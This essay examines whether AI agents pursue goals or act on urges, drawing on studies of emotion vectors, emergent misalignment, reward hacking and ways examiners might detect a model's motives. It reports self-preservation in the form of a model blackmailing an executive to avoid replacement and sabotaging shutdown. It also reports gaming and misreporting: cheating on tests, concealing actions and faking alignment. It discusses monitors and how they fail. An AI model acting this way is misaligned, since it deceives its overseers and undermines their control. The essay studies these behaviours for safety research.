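The calculation doesn't apply to an agent with only an urge to run right. We could find a reward function that fits everything the agent did in training, but this function would not guide its choices in the new situation. It would run right whether or not that led to being shut down. An urge could still make an agent avoid an off switch, for instance if the switch looked like the monsters it had learned to dodge. But disabling the switch in advance would require the agent to predict what the switch could prevent.

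Planning alone isn't enough to support the argument either. The Sokoban agent plans, but only how to push boxes, which doesn't seem to require its network to represent its own shutdown. The argument applies only to an agent that can plan over a wide range of situations and whose goal still applies in situations it never encountered in training. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent's goal is random, which is doubtful because an agent's training history strongly affects what it later pursues. A goal that isn't random could make the agent either more or less likely to avoid shutdown.

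### Mixtures, and whether urges become goals

A policy could combine urges with planning. In the maze network, nearby cheese may trigger an urge to approach, which the agent acts on using a general ability to find routes. An angry person who works out how to use hot sauce as a weapon also combines an urge with planning. Such an agent would cope well with detours but give up when the cue disappeared. Researchers could test this by moving the cheese further away as the agent approaches it. If nearness sustains the pursuit, the agent should often turn back towards the corner, even when it could still easily reach the cheese.

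Shard theory predicts that urges will become more like goals as a system grows more capable. Udell's baby first learns to reach for a lollipop when he sees one. He may then learn that crying brings the lollipop close enough to reach. As he learns more actions that lead to the lollipop in different situations, his behaviour looks more and more like the pursuit of an outcome.

Udell expects that the larger shards will eventually predict one another's effects and bargain. In one of his examples, a person turns down a place at a prestigious law school because they fear it would make them more selfish. The shards that now control the choice prevent a rival shard from gaining strength. He argues that if all the shards bargained perfectly, the system would act much like one that maximises a single utility function combining all their aims.

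However, a policy can predict an outcome without pursuing it, just as an angry person may know what shouting will lead to and still shout. For an urge to become a goal, the prediction has to start guiding behaviour, and training will encourage this only if it earns more reward. That is likely in tasks like Sokoban and much less likely in tasks like CoinRun, where running right already works.

It's also unclear which goal an urge would turn into. An urge to run right could become the goal of reaching the end of the level, of being as far right as possible, or of always moving fast. All three fit the agent's past behaviour, so an agent reasoning about its own urge could settle on any of them. Greater reasoning ability might then cause a second misgeneralisation, in which the agent turns a fairly harmless urge into a goal that it pursues even where the cue never appears.

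Bush and colleagues found that their agent began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra processing time. Researchers could look for a similar change from urges to goals by saving copies of an agent throughout training and giving each copy the same four tests. If shard theory is right, later copies should respond more to devaluation than earlier ones, at least when the task rewards planning. Adams's rats changed in the opposite direction, from pressing the lever for the food to pressing it out of habit, so we can't assume that more training always leads towards goals.

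## Emotion-like states and misgeneralisation in language models

Language models pick up dispositions from human writing before they receive any reward. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that predicts text well must have learned something about emotions and how they affect what people do. Post-training then teaches the model to behave as a helpful assistant, partly through reward. If the model uses what it learned about emotions when it acts as an assistant, it may have states that work like urges even though reward did not create them.

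*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes emotion-like states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. The researchers call these states functional emotions because they influence the model's behaviour much as an emotion would, but do not claim that the model feels anything.

### Finding the emotion vectors

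The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each one. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each piece of text. For each emotion, they extracted the characteristic pattern of activations, leaving out what neutral text also produces. This pattern is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of possible activations.

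If h is the list of activations at one point in a text and v is an emotion's vector, scaled to length 1, then h · v measures how active the emotion is at that point. Researchers can also steer the model by adding some of the vector:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

With α = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the activations. A negative α pushes the model away from the emotion.

Related emotions had similar vectors, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. The vectors differed mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense or energetic it is). Psychologists have found the same two dimensions in human emotion.

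The vectors also responded to what a situation meant. In one prompt, a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol said they felt great and asked for help getting more. As the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and "calm" became less active, although the user's tone stayed cheerful. The "surprised" vector spiked when a user mentioned an attached contract that was missing. During a long programming session, "desperate" became active when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used.

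These states are mostly short-lived. When the model writes a story, its emotion vectors track the characters' emotions, and they may return to reflecting the assistant's situation when the story ends. The model has separate representations for the current speaker and the other party, but neither set is specific to the assistant. When the researchers relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found much the same vectors.

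An urge should last for a whole episode, so the researchers also looked for a more lasting state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters had an emotion that they did not always show. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A language model's behaviour could still be as persistent as an urge without a lasting state, because the model can look back at earlier text each time it produces a word and reactivate the same emotion.

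### What steering changed

Researchers at Anthropic first tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model usually chose the activity that more strongly activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with such a vector while the model read one of the options made it more likely to choose that option.

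In one test of misbehaviour, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. The released version rarely does this, but it often recognises the scenario as a test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one.

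The other test used programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was possible. The test lists all rose in equal steps, so a formula could give the right totals quickly. In one run, the model's function checked only ten numbers in a list for equal steps before applying the formula, so it would have given wrong totals for many other lists. The "desperate" vector's activation rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell when the cheat passed the tests.

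The table gives the rates of misbehaviour with and without steering at a strength of 5%.

| Behaviour | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" or more "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing the executive | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. When the model was steered away from "calm", its reasoning was full of capital letters and included questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

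Other emotions had less predictable effects. Increasing "angry" slightly led to more blackmail, but increasing it a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. Increasing either "happy" or "sad" led to less blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant does not determine its effect. Increasing "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more willing to go along with users' doubtful claims, while reducing them made it harsh.

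### Urge, goal or character

The "desperate" state clearly meets two of the three conditions for an urge. Cues such as failed tests and a shrinking allowance trigger it. It also favours a type of action, roughly drastic measures and shortcuts, and the model finds different ways to take them. In one setting the model threatens an executive, and in another it exploits a pattern in the test data.

It is much less clear that the model represents no outcome that guides the behaviour and would end it once achieved. The model reasoned about what the executive feared and chose a threat for its expected effect. The activation of the "desperate" vector also fell once the cheat had passed the tests, as we would expect if the model had the goal of passing them. Perhaps "desperate" only changes how much weight the model gives to a goal it already has, such as staying in operation, much as emotions strengthen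 and weaken desires on Yip's view.

We cannot tell from the rates in the table which of these possibilities is correct. Steering towards "desperate" raised the odds of blackmail from 22:78 to 72:28, or about ninefold. The vector could have produced this increase by making drastic actions more attractive in themselves, or by making the model place more value on staying in operation.

Outcome devaluation could help test whether the vector strengthens a goal or works as an urge. Researchers could add an email saying that the company has cancelled the replacement, and steer the model towards "desperate" anyway. If the vector strengthens the goal of staying in operation, the model should have no reason to threaten anyone. If it works as an urge, the model should still be inclined to do something drastic, perhaps to someone else. In the programming tasks, researchers could tell the model that nobody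 will count the test results.

The behaviour under strong anger steering is the most urge-like result. Alex exposed the affair, which acted against the executive but did nothing to keep Alex running. The angry people Wiegman describes similarly lash out in ways that could not resolve their anger. But strong steering, like the edits to the Heist agent, may produce abnormal states, so this result may be evidence of a disrupted plan rather than an urge.

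It is also unclear whose desperation this is. The model uses the same vectors for any character it writes about, and Anthropic compares it to a method actor who gets inside a character's head. On this view, the desperation belongs to Alex, or to the assistant playing Alex. It still matters, because the system writes Alex's emails, and they would do harm if it could send them to real people.

### Emotions or situations

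Stories about desperate people are also about people who have run out of options, so a vector extracted from these stories could represent the emotion, the situation or both. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the model may organise its activity around features of situations, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe situations in emotional language, emotion vectors would then capture only part of this structure.

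Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for unpleasant ones made the model stop and think. Vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as the vector for "paranoid". Although one is a character trait and the other a mood, both go with situations that call for care.

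In another episode, the model tried to prove something that had no proof. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and dropped when it settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds these pleasant emotions anomalous, since the model had achieved nothing, and thinks they fit better with handing in finished work.

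This is weaker evidence than it seems, because emotions depend on how someone sees a situation, and people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the text should look desperate, but a person can act out of desperation while staying outwardly composed. It is also unsurprising that different emotions lead to different kinds of misbehaviour, although Peiris is right that an account would be hard to refute if it could name a new emotion for every case.

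Peiris's proposed tests would be more informative. In two episodes, the Mythos model concealed what it had done. In one, it widened a confidence interval, the range it gave for an estimate, to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into many separate features, and found active features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. It did not report how active the emotion vectors were. If they were flat while the concealment features were strongly active, something other than the emotions would have driven the concealment. For the episodes of cheating, researchers could check whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. If so, desperation would be unlikely to be the cause.

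One measurement suggests that emotions explain only part of misgeneralisation. A feature for unsafe code was closest to vectors for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, but its cosine similarity to them was only about 0.13 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). This evidence is not conclusive, because the feature might still be a mixture of many emotions.

Whether the vector represents an emotion matters less than one might expect for the choice between goals and urges. If it instead represents "few options left", and this makes drastic action more likely, the model still has a state that a cue triggers and that favours a type of action, which is a good description of an urge.

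### States without a human counterpart

Even if the vectors represent emotions when the model writes about people, the same state might have a different function when the model works on a task. The "desperate" vector might then represent something like pursuing a task under tight constraints. Desperation tends to make people reason badly, yet the model steered towards it could plan its blackmail efficiently. In a pair of published transcripts, that model reasoned for about 780 words, while the model steered away from "calm" used about 1,430, many of them on distress and second thoughts. One pair of transcripts is weak evidence, but the difference fits the finding that cheating driven by the "desperate" vector often shows no visible sign of desperation.

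The "nervous" vector raises a similar doubt. Making a person less nervous does not usually remove their scruples, but making the model less nervous seems to have removed some of its scruples. Perhaps this state works as a check on the model's conduct, and post-training attached that check to a representation the model had learned from descriptions of nervous people. Alternatively, the vector may combine several mechanisms that a finer method would distinguish.

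The label matters because people use it to predict how a model will behave. Someone who hears that a model is desperate may expect agitation and mistakes, and so overlook a model that is calmly cheating. But the human vocabulary has also been useful, because it led the researchers to try "calm" as a remedy for blackmail, which worked.

### Emotion without a settled character

For Aristotle, good character is a stable disposition to feel and act well, which takes more than having suitable emotions from time to time. He distinguished people who have this disposition from people who do the right thing against their inclinations. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) uses this distinction to argue that the emotion vectors fall well short of a character.

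Zare thinks that an artificial character would need three things that current language models lack:

- **Stakes of its own.** Some condition must matter to the system's continued working. A flat battery stops a robot, whereas a model can ignore a sentence about a flat battery.
- **Continuity over time.** Past events must change how the system evaluates new ones, and not just supply more text to read.
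- **An integrated self-model.** The system must link its history and its values to itself, so that a new instruction cannot simply replace them.

Zare accepts that the vectors affect behaviour, but thinks this is only part of what an emotion does. In people and animals, an emotion also coordinates attention, memory and readiness to act. An emotion, unlike a belief, also has no simple test for correctness. We can only ask whether it suits the situation, which requires a standard that researchers cannot find in the model's activations.

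Zare argues convincingly that we can't infer from "calm" that a model is even-tempered. But the argument doesn't show that models lack urges, because urges require none of the three conditions. A moth flies to a lamp without having a history or self-model. A model's parameters can also hold a stable disposition to become desperate in certain circumstances, even if each episode has no lasting effect on the model. Zare acknowledges arguing for the three conditions without demonstrating that they are necessary.

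To study the state that appears when a model runs short of text, Zare proposes giving one agent a budget that really runs out and another a budget that the prompt merely describes. If the real shortage reorganised the agent's planning and the described one did not, the state would depend on more than the wording of the prompt. In another proposed experiment, researchers would steer a model for some time, stop, and check whether it returns to its earlier behaviour in contexts that do not repeat the original instructions. They would compare it with a second model that behaves identically in ordinary evaluations but for a different reason, such as a prompt instead of training. If both recover in the same way, the experiment has not detected a deeper disposition.

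### Narrow training that spreads

Training can change a model's behaviour far outside the situations it covers. When Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, they found that gloomy and reflective emotions had become more active and exuberant ones less so. The changes on neutral prompts had a correlation of 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult prompts. Post-training seems to have shifted the model's emotional tone in general, rather than teaching it a separate response to each kind of situation.

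Very narrow training can cause more worrying changes, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment (*Nature*, January 2026). Owain Evans, who leads the research group, describes the basic design of the experiment in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The researchers took a well-behaved language model and gave it a small amount of extra training on examples in which users were given insecure code without being told about the flaws. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis.

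In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on data that contained no bad behaviour, only 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer and soup. No single fact identified anyone, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model then gave Hitler's name as its own and expressed his political views, although the data had excluded politics. The method also worked with early US presidents, who had appeared much less in the model's earlier training data.

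A third experiment used recipes as training data. Most were normal, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. When someone asked the model how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

Cheating that a model learns by itself can also lead to other misbehaviour. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in realistic programming environments where it learned to get reward by cheating on the tasks. The model then cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers had it help with a real codebase for safety research, it tried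 to sabotage the work.

Little of this is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, which requires correct training feedback. Evans's team rewarded insecure code on purpose, and MacDiarmid's model earned reward for solutions its designers did not want. But as in CoinRun, the underlying problem is that more than one disposition fits the training data. The biographical facts come closest to a true case, because a developer could check every training answer and find nothing wrong.

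### The persona account

Qureshi asked Evans why a model should become bad in general when it could just learn to write bad code. Evans has no complete explanation, and points out that neural networks can learn very specific behaviours. His leading idea is that the model is always simulating a character, the assistant, and that the extra training changes which character it simulates. An assistant who sabotages Python code but is otherwise honest and kind would be very odd, and the pretraining data would have contained few examples of one, so a generally malicious assistant is more likely.

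Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise:

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model initially assigns a probability of 0.989 to a helpful character, 0.01 to a generally malicious one and 0.001 to one that is malicious only about code. The helpful character writes insecure code 1% of the time, and each of the others does so 90% of the time. After ten insecure answers, the helpful character has a probability close to zero. The two malicious characters were equally likely to give those answers, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at ten to one, and the generally malicious character ends up with about 91%.

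The same reasoning can explain the recipes. Suppose the training data also includes ten harmless answers on other subjects, which the narrowly malicious character would always give and the generally malicious one would give only half the time. These answers favour the narrow character by about 1,000 to one. The ratio of ten to one in favour of general malice becomes about one to a hundred, so the narrow character now has a probability of about 99%. The good data favours a character that behaves well except in the circumstances where the bad examples occurred, and does not restore the helpful assistant. This is also why such misbehaviour can return after an apparent repair.

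The persona account differs from the other explanations in which behaviour it predicts will spread. If training on insecure code had produced an urge, we would expect more sabotage where the model meets similar cues, such as requests for other kinds of program. If it had produced a goal of harming users, we would expect harm wherever the model saw an opportunity. We would not expect either to make a model add Nazis to the guest list for a historical dinner party, as one of these models did. That harms nobody, but a certain kind of person might do it. The persona account fits even better with the model that gave Hitler's mother's name when asked for its own mother's name.

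The account adds another way for a model to acquire goals and urges. The distinction between them still applies, since a character can have both. In CoinRun, training had to strengthen a disposition before the agent could have it. A language model has already learned about many kinds of people and what they want, so a small amount of training may give it a whole set of goals and urges that no reward directly strengthened.

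This may also limit Turner's argument that agents will not usually pursue reward. A language model that has learned to cheat may come to simulate the kind of AI that cheats, and people often portray such an AI in writing as wanting reward. The private reasoning of MacDiarmid's model fits this explanation, but the model might instead have been repeating a familiar story about AI that has little to do with why it cheated.

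Evans guesses that most sophisticated planning in current models happens through a persona, with no alien agent hidden underneath. He sees reward hacking as a possible exception, because models that otherwise behave like helpful assistants still cheat, so some of the motivation to get reward may lie outside the character. The recipe model is also hard to explain as a persona. Someone who becomes a criminal whenever the sea is mentioned is hardly a recognisable person, and the model's behaviour can be described at least as well as a response triggered by a cue.

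The persona account may also be hard to disprove, since we can invent a character to suit any behaviour. To test it, researchers could ask people to read the training data and predict how someone who gave those answers would behave in unrelated situations. If these predictions matched the model's behaviour better than predictions based on how similar the new situations are to the training data, this would be good evidence for personas. Evans's team did something close to this with the biographical facts, because anyone who worked out whose facts they were could have predicted the politics.

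### Agents that investigate their own test

Suppose a developer tests a group of language-model agents on a hard task, and many of them abandon it to find out how the test is scored. They share what they learn and discuss the scoring at length in their written reasoning.

These agents seem to be acting to achieve an outcome. They are working together on an unfamiliar problem, which is hard to explain as a fixed response to a cue. Their behaviour looks more like pursuing a goal, or at least acting on an urge with a lot of planning. The scoring system matters only in relation to their performance, so their goal may be a good score, with knowledge of the scoring as a means to it.

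However, the agents' reasoning may leave out part of what drives them, just as the Claude model that cheated under the influence of "desperate" sometimes gave no sign of it in its reasoning. An agent that wants a high score might also behave and reason in much the same way as one that responds to any test by looking for the scorer. To separate them, researchers could repeat the test with a worthless score, for example by telling the agents that their results are already final. Agents that wanted a high score should then lose interest in the scoring system, while agents with an urge to investigate it should carry on.

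Even if the agents do want a good score, whether their behaviour is goal misgeneralisation depends on what their earlier training rewarded. If it rewarded only honest solutions, a good score is a proxy that matched the intended goal during training but no longer does. If it sometimes rewarded exploiting a scorer, the agents learned that behaviour from incorrect feedback, which is not goal misgeneralisation.

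## Detecting a misgeneralised disposition

Suppose a company is about to release a programming assistant and finds that it sometimes cheats on its tests. An examiner has to find out what drives the cheating, because this affects where else the assistant might misbehave. The accounts of goals, urges and emotions mostly describe people and animals, so their implications for this examination are largely inferred.

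### What to look for

If the assistant has the goal of passing the tests, it should represent passing as an outcome and have more than one way of achieving it. The examiner could test this by closing the loophole the assistant has been using and seeing whether it finds another, such as editing the test file.

If the assistant cheats because of an urge, something in the situation sets off the cheating. The examiner could remove one feature of the situation at a time, such as an error message or a deadline, until the cheating stops. An urge should also produce the same type of action in situations where it achieves nothing.

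An emotion-like state might instead change how the assistant trades off its goals without changing the goals themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant assigns a value of V to passing and −20 to getting caught. If it expects to get caught with probability q, cheating is worthwhile when V is greater than 20q. If V is normally 5, the assistant would cheat only when the risk is below 25%. If repeated failure raises V to 15, it would cheat at any risk below 75%. The examiner could vary the stated risk and see where the cheating stops, with and without a run of failures beforehand. If an urge is driving the cheating, changing the risk should have much less effect.

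Anthropic also measured how far steering shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences between activities. On average, the "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An activity that used to win half its comparisons with a rival would then win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector, or about 15% with the "hostile" one.

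This evidence falls slightly short of what the examiner needs because the researchers applied the vector only to the descriptions of certain activities. That may have made those activities seem better or worse without changing what the model cared about. They also steered ten times as strongly as in the main blackmail comparison. A better test would keep the state active for the whole conversation and leave the descriptions alone.

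### Different motives can produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. There are always many such functions. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all, because no action is then better than another. Less trivial alternatives come from giving each situation s an arbitrary value Φ(s) and changing the reward for moving from s to s′ to

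R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, this leaves the best policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel out along the way.

Suppose an agent starts at square A of a corridor and can walk through B to C, where the episode ends. The agent gets 10 points for reaching C, loses 1 for each step, and loses nothing for standing still. Let γ be 1, and give B a value of 4 and the other squares a value of 0.

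| Move | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 |
| B to C | 9 | 5 |
| B back to A | −1 | −5 |
| Whole walk from A to C | 8 | 8 |

Under either reward, the best policy is to walk straight to C. An agent with only an urge to move right would do the same, so watching more ordinary walks can't distinguish the three kinds of agent. But if the designers remove the 10 points at C, an agent that maximises the original reward should stay at A, one that maximises the changed reward should go to B and stop, and one with only the urge to move right should still walk to C.

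*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests a similar method for language models, which would use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows. The additional evidence could narrow the possibilities, but only if the explanations and the readings of internal activity are reliable.

Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model describes how training can leave the motive open. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, it asks which "cognitive patterns" act in training in ways that give them influence over the system after release. Here, a cognitive pattern is roughly a part of the system's processing that drives its choices. Three kinds should do well:

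- **Fitness-seekers** want this influence for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, and want influence because it will give them the power to achieve it.
- **Kludges** pursue a collection of proxies that worked in training, such as writing the expected test answers into a program and flattering users.

All three would cheat whenever training rewards cheating. After release, a schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a completely new strategy competently. Mallen describes kludges as pursuing proxies, but a collection of urges could survive the same selection process.

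Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which could be the main influence on them. The model also assumes that one way of behaving in training is best. If several ways are almost equally good, different motives might already lead to different behaviour in training. Mallen also expects motives to change after release as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, so the results of an earlier examination could become outdated.

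The evidence needed depends on what the examiner wants to claim. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour leads to, and why it behaves that way. Finding that an assistant cheats in 30% of runs does not show why it cheats, but they think such findings can justify monitoring and further investigation. A claim about motive needs interventions that rule out other explanations. This seems the right standard, since a company can restrict a cheating assistant before anyone knows its motive.

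### A rare cue is easy to miss

An urge shows itself only when its cue is present. If the cue appears in a proportion p of tests, the probability that n independent tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a cue that can trigger the misgeneralised behaviour appears in one test in 1,000, an examiner who runs 1,000 tests has about a 63% chance of including it at least once, and needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the cue triggers the behaviour only one time in five, the examiner needs about 15,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. At the same rate, a system that handles a million conversations a day would encounter the cue about 1,000 times a day.

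Gupta and colleagues found that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. If a cue appears in one of every 1,000 questions, a set of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including it. This estimate also assumes that the questions are independent, and a thousand rewordings of one scenario may amount to little more than one test.

More tests don't help if none of them contains the cue. The model that Evans's team trained on poisonous seafood recipes gave ordinary advice about making money unless the prompt mentioned the maritime industry. An examiner who could read the training data would see that the recipes were for seafood, but one with only the finished model might never think to mention the sea. It therefore makes sense to look first for features that almost always accompanied the rewarded behaviour in training, though this is an inference from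 how proxies arise.

A misgeneralised goal should be easier to find than a misgeneralised urge in one respect, because it can affect behaviour wherever the system sees an opportunity to pursue it. But a goal, unlike an urge, may also give the system a reason to behave well during tests it recognises.

Scoring errors are a further problem when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in three of 3,000 tests and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the examiner will have about 30 false alarms. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways, varying the language model that acted as judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

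Researchers gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. Afterwards, their judge rated 5.88% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. A low rate of bad answers after narrow training may therefore come from disruption caused by unusual training, so examiners should measure that effect before looking for a motive.

### Varying the cue and the outcome separately

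Once the examiner has identified a possible cue and a possible outcome, they can test all four combinations, with each present or absent. For the programming assistant, the cue might be a run of failures and the outcome a passing result that counts. The invented cheating rates below show what each explanation might predict.

| What drives the cheating | Failures, result counts | Failures, result doesn't count | No failures, result counts | No failures, result doesn't count |
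|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal of passing | 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| An urge that failure sets off | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| A state that strengthens the goal | 60% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

The failures should come from an earlier, unrelated task. If the assistant failed at the current task, it would learn that honest methods don't work there. It would then have a good reason to cheat more even if its goal of passing hadn't changed, and its results would look like those of an assistant whose goal had become stronger.

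Existing experiments have covered parts of this design. Arghal and colleagues presented a cue without its usual outcome when they put useless keys in mazes without doors. GPT-OSS-20B took detours to pick up the keys, which suggests that the key itself attracted the model but doesn't show whether the model wanted it for its own sake.

Changing one part of a test can also overturn an interpretation of it. Gupta and colleagues describe experiments in which some language models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The original researchers discussed this as self-preservation. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. A model may therefore sabotage a shutdown mechanism because it is an obstacle to the task, without having any aim of staying in operation.

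These tests depend on the model accepting what the examiner tells it. A model told that its result doesn't count may not believe it, or may take the remark as a sign that someone is testing it. The examiner should try several ways of making the outcome worthless, preferably including some the model can check for itself.

### Reading motives from internal activity

Probes read a model's activations directly, but that may not avoid these difficulties. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on examples that contained falsehoods but no attempt to deceive anyone. In some, the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or answered as a medieval peasant. In others, it translated someone else's lie or played an actor rehearsing one, such as a student's excuse that their grandmother had just had surgery.

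The probes often classified these honest answers as deceptive. They seem to have learned, at least partly, what deceptive text tends to look like, whether or not the model intends to deceive. A probe for a goal could similarly respond whenever the model reads or writes about the outcome, even when the model isn't pursuing it.

Attempts to detect goal-directedness in general have a related problem. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who treated training on sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models trained on sparse feedback from those of models trained on dense feedback. Such a classifier might recognise the effects of a training method without detecting any goal. The CoinRun agent was also trained on sparse feedback, and it may have had only an urge.

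Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study as a good example. It found that a single direction in the activations of several language models controlled whether they refused harmful requests. When the researchers removed that direction, the models stopped refusing, but their scores on general tests hardly changed. This shows that the direction helped cause the refusals, but not that the models were pursuing an outcome. A direction that switches on one type of action for many kinds of request would fit an urge at least as well as a goal.

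A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues note that the direction that best predicts a behaviour often differs from the one that best changes it. A probe can therefore be a useful warning even if steering along its direction has no effect, but it then provides little evidence about what causes the behaviour.

### Monitoring emotion vectors

Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors during training and use, and checking the model's output more closely when "desperate" or "panicked" spikes. It argues that desperation can arise in many situations, so one monitor might catch problems that a list of specific bad behaviours would miss. Monitoring would be especially useful for urges, because the examiner could find an unknown cue by looking at what came just before each spike.

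There is some evidence that the warning can come early. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model started its reply. But six versions of one scenario are too few to show how well a monitor would work in ordinary use.

False alarms are likely, because the vectors also respond to other people's emotions and to harmful requests. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. The "angry" vector became active when the model recognised the harm in a user's request for help getting young, low-income players to spend more on a game. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 in every 100,000 conversations lead to misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90 of these and wrongly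 flags 5% of the others would raise about 5,085 alarms, fewer than 2% of them correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers another automatic check.

A monitor that detects only spikes could also miss dangers caused by the absence of a state. For example, reducing the "nervous" state made Claude more willing to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model trained not to express emotions may learn to mask its internal states.

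Other models also have emotion vectors, but a monitor built for one may not work on another. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's study on two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main difference between the vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The correlations reached 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, close to the 0.81 Anthropic found for Claude.

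The match appeared at different depths in the two networks. In Apertus it was almost absent in the first half of the layers and strong from about two thirds of the way through, where Anthropic took most of its readings from Claude. In Gemma it was strongest in the first 16 of 42 layers, and in later layers it largely disappeared when the researchers used stories written by Apertus. Those layers may still have held the information in another form, since the overall arrangement of Gemma's vectors changed little from layer to layer.

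Which model wrote the stories also affected how well the vectors captured emotional intensity. For both models, the correlation was above 0.4 when Gemma had written the stories, but only about 0.2 or less when Apertus had. The researchers used nine stories per emotion, compared with Anthropic's 1,200, so some of the differences may be noise. They did no steering, so their results don't show whether the vectors influence what these models do. Anyone who wants to use such a monitor would have to find the right layer for each model and test whether the vectors there predict misbehaviour.

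### Asking the model

An examiner could also ask the model why it cheated. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models can show some awareness of their misalignment from narrow training, and that this awareness changes when further training realigns them. If so, a model's answers could help an examiner decide what to investigate. But a model could correctly report that it tends to give harmful answers without being able to identify the cause.

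*Leveraging Introspection for Alignment* (Schachter, 2026) describes two studies that improved models' reports about themselves. In one, researchers activated a concept inside the language model Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse and adding a small trained adjustment helped it identify the concept without increasing false reports. In the other, a trained add-on enabled models to describe behaviours they had learned in extra training. Researchers asked, among other things, whether the models had unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts, which is close to asking about the cue for an urge.

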